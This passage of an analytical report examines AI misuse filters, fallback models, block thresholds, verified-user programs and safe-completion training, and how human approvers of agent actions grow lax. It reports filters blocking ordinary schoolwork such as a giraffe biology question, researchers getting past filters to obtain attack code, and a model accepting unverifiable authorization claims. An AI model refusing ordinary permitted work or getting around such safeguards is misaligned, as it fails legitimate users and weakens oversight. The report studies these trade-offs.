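Reviews of finished code show a similar drift over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects, across 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

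Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish the cause, but they think habituation is the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also reduced their comments most. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and the study didn't measure code quality. The trial avoids this problem because everyone except the person approving the commands knew which one was dangerous.

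A better display may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people who checked the work of a computer-use agent. When shown the usual list of steps, participants missed small errors that had large effects. With a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

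### What remains of the reliable expert

The theory of learning to defer allows for experts who make mistakes, provided the designer knows how often they err. The trial suggests that a designer who treats logged approvals as evidence of what the user wanted will badly overestimate the user's reliability.

But the trial doesn't show that a checker knows better than the user what the user wants. Its commands were obviously dangerous, so anyone who read them could have stopped them, and the testers failed mainly because they weren't paying attention. In the tasks of Yang and colleagues, by contrast, the checkers couldn't know whose files the user meant unless the user told them.

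This is a reason to let the checker block plainly dangerous actions and save the user's attention for questions only the user can answer. Users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that they do engage with some requests, though a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command.

Experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners do but also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They seem to be moving toward watching the work and stepping in, which is a reasonable way to supervise changes that can be undone. An interruption may come too late to stop a deletion on a shared server, so the agent has to ask whose branches to delete before it runs the command.

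## Misuse filters in service: blocking, weaker models and limited answers

A coding agent can ask its user whose branches to delete, but asking a stranger whether they are planning an attack reveals little. So a company that releases a powerful model has to decide how to treat everyone who sends a certain kind of request. It can block the request, have a weaker model answer it, or train the model to leave out the most harmful information.

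Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one). The filters are separate AI systems that run alongside Fable. If one flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, then the next most capable model, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said it had tuned the filters conservatively and they triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

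For the most part, these filters classify tasks and not users. A later post by Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a system with its owner's permission.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other tools already find.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging.

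The filter aims to block everything in the first two categories, and it also blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual use. According to the post, a legitimate penetration test differs from a crime in who does the work and under what authorization, but the filter treats the two alike. Anthropic therefore judged purpose once for the whole category, and the filter only has to recognize the category. A reader can check the category label, so Anthropic could measure the filter's calibration against it. But even perfect calibration wouldn't show what share of penetration-testing requests comes from criminals.

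### A deliberately wide safety margin

Anthropic's filters block some requests that are probably harmless, and the company calls these its safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In this report's terms, Anthropic set a low threshold for blocking.

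The cost-based threshold partly explains this, because misuse of a stronger model can do more damage. Anthropic adds that the margin helps against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a filter. Suppose a jailbreak can cut a filter's estimated odds of harm to a tenth. A filter that blocks at odds of 1 to 1,000 will then miss some requests that it would have caught without the jailbreak. Blocking at 1 to 10,000 would still catch them all, but it would also block every harmless request with estimated odds between the two thresholds.

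Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test from June 2026, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus answered all of them, while Fable's filters blocked 43.

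| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The filter hardly distinguished coursework from the research it was meant to catch. That result is clearer than the one the test's write-up emphasizes, that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, because a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. The test is consistent with the figure of less than 5% of sessions, since it deliberately used subjects near the filter's boundary and most people use Fable for other things.

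Users also objected to a filter they couldn't see. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to make its safeguard on the development of frontier language models visible after sharp criticism, including from safety experts who usually side with the company. Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its filters. A hidden filter does more harm per mistake than a visible one, because users who don't know they've been blocked can't ask elsewhere or report the error.

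### How a fallback changes the threshold

A wrong block costs a legitimate user less if another model answers. Let F be the loss to a legitimate user who gets the weaker model, and W the harm that a malicious user can do with the weaker model's answer. As before, H is the loss from fully helping a harmful user and B the loss from refusing a legitimate one. Falling back is better than answering when

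$$p > \frac{F}{F + H - W}$$

and refusing is better than falling back when

$$p > \frac{B-F}{B-F+W}$$

With H = 1000 and B = 1, a company that can only answer or refuse should refuse when the probability of malicious intent is above about 0.001. Suppose a legitimate user loses only 0.2 by getting the weaker model (F = 0.2), and a malicious user gets a tenth of the help (W = 100). The company should then switch to the weaker model above about 0.0002, less than a quarter of the old threshold, and refuse only above about 0.008. A company with a weaker model to fall back on should therefore flag many more requests but refuse fewer.

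Fable passes some requests to Opus, which has its own filters and refuses some of them. Anthropic also matches the filters to the model's capability. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 needs no biology fallback, but the more capable Opus 5.5 does, and it falls back to Opus 5.

The argument depends on W being much smaller than H. Opus can probably answer a question about igniting a firework display as well as Fable can. If so, H − W is zero, the first threshold rises to 1, and falling back is pointless.

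Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers got past the filters and had Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. The US government responded on June 12 with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic then found in its own tests that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter before the model returned on July 1. The filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

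On the formula alone, this filter prevents almost no harm, because it sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8, which can do the same work. It makes more sense as part of a margin around capabilities that only Fable has, and as a condition for returning the model to service.

F isn't always small, either. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, Claude Code with Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable handled itself, 17.6% of those that the filters diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These figures imply that the filters diverted about 15% of the tasks. They don't measure the loss from diversion, because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest. On the tasks that Fable handled itself, Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%, seven points fewer than Fable, so a loss of several points is plausible.

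The loss is much larger where no fallback exists. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable's accuracy drops from 93% to 56% if refusals count as wrong answers, so the filters must have stopped about two questions in five. In the exam test above, some requests to Opus also returned plain error messages instead of answers, and according to the write-up, one such error can halt a system of cooperating agents.

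Smaller losses also add up. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that after a fallback, a conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, and that the same filter may then trigger again because the flagged message is still in the conversation. A file or search result that the user didn't write can also trigger it. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears, to make coordinated attacks on the filters more expensive.

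### What the August update changed

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Everyday questions about health, lab results and school biology now mostly reach Fable. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which is now Opus 5.

A company can get such a reduction by raising the threshold, but the filter then misses more dangerous requests. It can instead train a better filter, which scores dangerous requests further above harmless ones. In an invented example, the scores of harmless and dangerous requests each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the two averages are 3 apart for the old filter and 4.4 apart for the better one.

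| Filter | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter, low threshold | 50% | 0.13% |
| Old filter, higher threshold | 7.5% | 5.9% |
| Better filter | 7.5% | 0.13% |

False blocks fall by 85% in both of the lower rows, but raising the threshold alone makes misses 44 times as common. The reduction in fallbacks isn't enough to tell which of these two rows applies.

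Anthropic says it rewrote the rules for what the filter should catch, described harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, made new training data from the rules and retrained the filter. The update therefore replaced the classifier rather than only moving a cut-off. Anthropic says the new version is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and that it checked that the filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research.

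The update also changed which blocks count as correct. When the rules covered almost all of biology, blocking the giraffe question followed them. Once the rules exempted education, the same block became an error that training could remove. Much of the 85% may well come from this narrower target, which helps users but is little evidence of how well the filter separates hard cases. The announcement gives no threshold or miss rate, so it is unclear whether Anthropic also moved the cut-off.

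### Later figures and missing ones

The reported reductions continued with later models. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that the cybersecurity filters in Claude Code intervened about 60% less often per session. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considered its safeguards as strong as the previous model's.

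These percentages are hard to compare because they measure different quantities. The August figure covers all biology-related fallbacks, whereas the September post applies the same 85% to harmless questions on elementary biology and medicine. That post also describes the 60% both as a reduction in false positives and as a reduction in interventions. If a filter intervenes 100 times and 80 of those interventions are errors, removing 60% of the errors reduces interventions by only 48%.

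The term "false positive" has two meanings. In the cybersecurity post, it is any harmless request that a filter blocks, including those in the safety margin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 uses it for blocks that Anthropic did not intend. The card reports that Fable 5.1 has a wider safety margin, because it is better at hacking, but fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Under the post's definition, that combination would require a better classifier or narrower rules. Anthropic could reduce false positives under the card's definition partly by deciding that it intended more of the blocks.

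In its posts on Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic published the following.

| Quantity | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | That the margin is wider than for earlier models | Its value |
| False blocks | Relative reductions, and a trigger rate below 5% of sessions at launch | The share of legitimate requests that the filters block |
| Misses | Results of tests with known attacks | The share of harmful or dual-use requests missed in service |
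| Base rate | Nothing | The share of users or requests that are harmful |
| User groups | Nothing by group | Rates by profession, country or language |

The tests with known attacks are encouraging but can't fill the gap. An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with or without any of 30 public jailbreaks. Anthropic doesn't say how many requests there were, so readers can't use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the true compliance rate. In over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty, participants found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. This is evidence about how hard the filters are to defeat entirely, but they can still miss ordinary requests.

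Without a base rate, outsiders can't judge whether the launch settings were reasonable. If the filters triggered in 5% of sessions and one session in 10,000 was truly dangerous, at most one flagged session in 500 was dangerous. The filters would then be worth having only if stopping a dangerous session prevents more than 500 times the loss from a wrong fallback. A biological weapon would easily meet that condition, even if dangerous sessions were a thousand times rarer. But this only compares the filters with having none, so it doesn't justify each part of the margin. Flagging questions about giraffes, for example, presumably had no benefit.

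Some of the gaps may be justified, since a published threshold would help attackers and Anthropic can't observe how many of its users mean harm. But it could have experts label a sample of the traffic to measure how often its filters miss content they should catch under its own rules. It could also publish false-block rates by language or profession, which matter because abstention can serve some groups much worse than others.

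### Verified users

For dual-use research, a filter that reads only the request cannot separate a vaccine developer from an attacker. Anthropic addresses this by checking who the users are. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organizations access to models with more permissive biology filters, and its Cyber Verification Program does the same for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), by November organizations could apply through both programs for Mythos, the same model as Fable with fewer restrictions.

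OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted version of OpenAI's services. The company looks at indicators such as an institution's biosafety and security controls. It admits that its standard safeguards can create a lot of friction for researchers with beneficial aims.

Verification is harder to fake than a statement in a prompt. Suppose one sender of a virology request in 1,000 means harm, and that 30% of legitimate senders can pass verification but only 0.3% of harmful ones can. The probability of harmful intent then falls to 0.00001 among those who pass, far below a cut-off of 0.0002. It rises to about 0.0014 among everyone else, so verification makes unverified senders look slightly more suspicious, including the 70% of legitimate senders who couldn't pass.

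Verification provides evidence about the account, not each request. A verified laboratory may employ someone with bad intentions or lose a password. Anthropic keeps its other safeguards in place for participants in the life sciences program.

Still, the model itself would be a poor substitute for such checks. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepts claims of authorization it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

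The programs reach only some of the people with legitimate requests. Anthropic invites organizations that do life sciences research to apply, and OpenAI limits its program to institutions that already have a service agreement with it. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations. An independent security researcher, a student or a small laboratory in another country may have a good reason to ask but no institution to vouch for them.

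Being verified for one purpose may not give a scientist access to every model. When Anthropic offered a discounted plan in August to the heads of academic and nonprofit laboratories, it checked that applicants qualified, but those who worked in biology or chemistry still had to use Opus models. The student defenders whom Campbell and colleagues studied would probably have had the same difficulty, because the organizers knew they were authorized but the model had no evidence beyond the students' own claims.

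Anthropic also says it is factoring "account trust signals" into its safeguards for Opus. This could help people with no institution behind them, such as a longtime user with an ordinary history. It would also mean two people could send the same request and get different answers for reasons neither can see.

### Limiting the answer

OpenAI has argued that models should focus less on who is asking and more on what their answers disclose. Yuan and colleagues gave their two wordings of the firework question to OpenAI's o3, a model trained to comply or refuse according to the apparent intent. It answered the neutral wording in full and flatly refused the one that sounded like a plan, so an attacker can get the full answer just by using the neutral wording.

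Their alternative, safe-completion training, has two stages. In the first, a model reads a written safety policy along with each request, reasons about it and writes an answer. The model being trained then learns to produce the same reasoning and answer without seeing the policy. It can answer directly, give high-level guidance without operational details, or refuse and suggest something else.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards each answer with

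$$r = h \cdot s$$

where s is safety and h is helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation of the policy gets s = 0 and so earns nothing, however helpful it is. A flat refusal is safe but has a low h. The model can also earn a high h indirectly, by explaining its refusal or offering a useful alternative. Suppose a full answer to the firework question has h = 1 and s = 0, a flat refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a checklist of questions for the supplier has h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to offer the checklist.

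This reward gives 0 to both a catastrophic answer and a completely useless refusal, whereas in the worked example's cost table, helping a harmful user is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a legitimate one. When the model can't reliably predict how the safety grader will judge a full answer, giving that answer earns more on average than the checklist if the chance of a zero is below 40%, because the checklist earns 0.6 and a full answer that passes earns 1. A model that has learned the policy well will rarely be this uncertain, but near the boundary the reward doesn't push it toward the caution that a cost-based threshold requires.

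Yuan and colleagues built two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, generating four answers per prompt and using another model to grade them. Safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4.

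That last gain is less impressive than it sounds, because the scale scores a bare refusal as 1, a refusal with safety advice as 2 and a useful alternative as 3. A model that goes from bare refusals to offering useful alternatives gains two points without answering anything it used to refuse.

People also judged 2,000 prompts on illegal activity, using their own idea of safety rather than OpenAI's policy. The second comparison in the table is between two products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in overall ability.

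| Measure | Refusal training | Safe-completion training | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The first two columns are the better evidence. They show a small gain in safety and a large gain in helpfulness, with the share of answers that reviewers called clearly unsafe falling by a third.

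On 620 prompts about biological risks, the two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe, and the one with the new training was about half a point more helpful. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to these prompts, 14.7% could do moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though GPT-5's greater ability may explain some of the difference.

Some of the benefit may be achievable without giving up the refusal boundary. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that changes the content of refusals but not the decision to refuse. The method alters the model's internal activations so that the model explains its refusals and offers alternatives.

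### A test with matched requests

If safe-completion training makes wording less important, a model should respond consistently to differently worded requests for the same task. Uppaal and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with OpenSafeIntent, a benchmark of 115 sets of matched benign, dual-use and malicious prompts, with four paraphrases of each dual-use prompt. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and four students reviewed the result.

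The benchmark gives unsafe answers zero and scores safe ones by how helpful they are. GPT-5.4 had the highest average of the 20 models, at 0.56, and the average for all models was 0.42. A perfect score isn't possible because a safe answer to a malicious request can offer little help. On dual-use prompts alone, GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 and the average for all models was 0.48.

Uppaal and colleagues then looked at how models had answered the dual-use prompts. Outright refusals were very rare.

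| Type of answer | Share of answers | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer on the original topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer task | More than half | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

High-level answers were unsafe at least as often as direct ones. An answer without instructions can still point out a system's weak spots or explain why a method works. This is a problem for any policy that, like OpenAI's, allows high-level summaries for borderline requests. For the firework question, an overview of how firing circuits work might be riskier than it looks, while the supplier's checklist changes the task and leaves the risky part to someone who can see the customer.

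However, the models chose which type of answer to give. They may have given high-level answers mostly to riskier prompts and concrete ones where a safer task was easy to find. Testing whether the type of answer causes the difference would require having the same model answer the same prompts with each type.

Rewording a prompt could still change whether the answer was safe. Each dual-use prompt came in five wordings. On average, the models answered all five safely in 53% of sets, all five unsafely in 21%, and gave a mixture in 25%. GPT-5.4's helpfulness varied a good deal between wordings when unsafe answers counted as zero, but little among its safe answers. Rewording seems to switch its answers between safe and unsafe, which is the weakness that Yuan and colleagues found in refusal training.

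A further test by Uppaal and colleagues suggests why. They gave a model the prompts it had answered unsafely and asked only which strategy would be right. GPT-5.4 often recognized that it should limit or refuse the answer. For such a model, checking the finished answer would probably help more than estimating the user's intent more accurately.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers behind all these figures, and it was less reliable on dual-use prompts than on the others. In a sample of one model's answers, people rated the harm in dual-use answers 0.71 points higher than the grader did, on a scale from 0 to 3. The true shares of unsafe answers may therefore be higher than the table shows.

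### How much intent estimation remains

The best argument for limiting the answer is that a company can inspect what its model writes but can't inspect a user's purpose. Attackers can word a request to seem harmless, but the wording doesn't change how much dangerous detail a given reply contains. Honest users may also lose little. When models in OpenSafeIntent answered both the benign and the dual-use version of a task safely, the dual-use answer was 0.04 less useful on a scale from 0 to 1.

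The harm an answer does depends on who receives it. A detailed protocol for growing a virus is useful to a vaccine laboratory but dangerous in the hands of a terrorist. Under a policy based only on the text of the request, both get the same reply, which either denies the laboratory information it needs or helps the terrorist. Companies created verified-user programs to avoid this choice.

OpenAI's policy still takes intent into account. If a user writes that they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even high-level information that the policy otherwise allows. This exception would have little safety reason behind it if limited answers were harmless. The scale that Yuan and colleagues used to grade harm also reflects how likely the harm is, which depends partly on how many of the people who ask mean to cause it.

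If a limited answer does no harm, as may be true of the supplier's checklist, it is at least as good as a refusal for every user, and the assistant can offer it without estimating the user's intent. If the answer gives a harmful user some help, with a loss of 50 as in the earlier example, refusing is better once the probability of harm exceeds about 0.018. The assistant then has to at least notice users who reveal a bad purpose.

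The choice between a full and a limited answer depends on intent in either case. If a limited answer is harmless but leaves a legitimate user 0.1 worse off, the assistant should give the full one only when the probability of harm is below 0.1/(H + 0.1). This threshold is about 0.0001 if H = 1000 and about 0.01 if H = 10. The lower value of H might be more accurate if the figures are in any manufacturer's data sheet. Limiting answers reduces the need to judge individuals, because a company can use the share of harmful senders for each kind of request. The company still has to estimate that share, and a show organizer who gets a limited answer still has to get the figures from the supplier.
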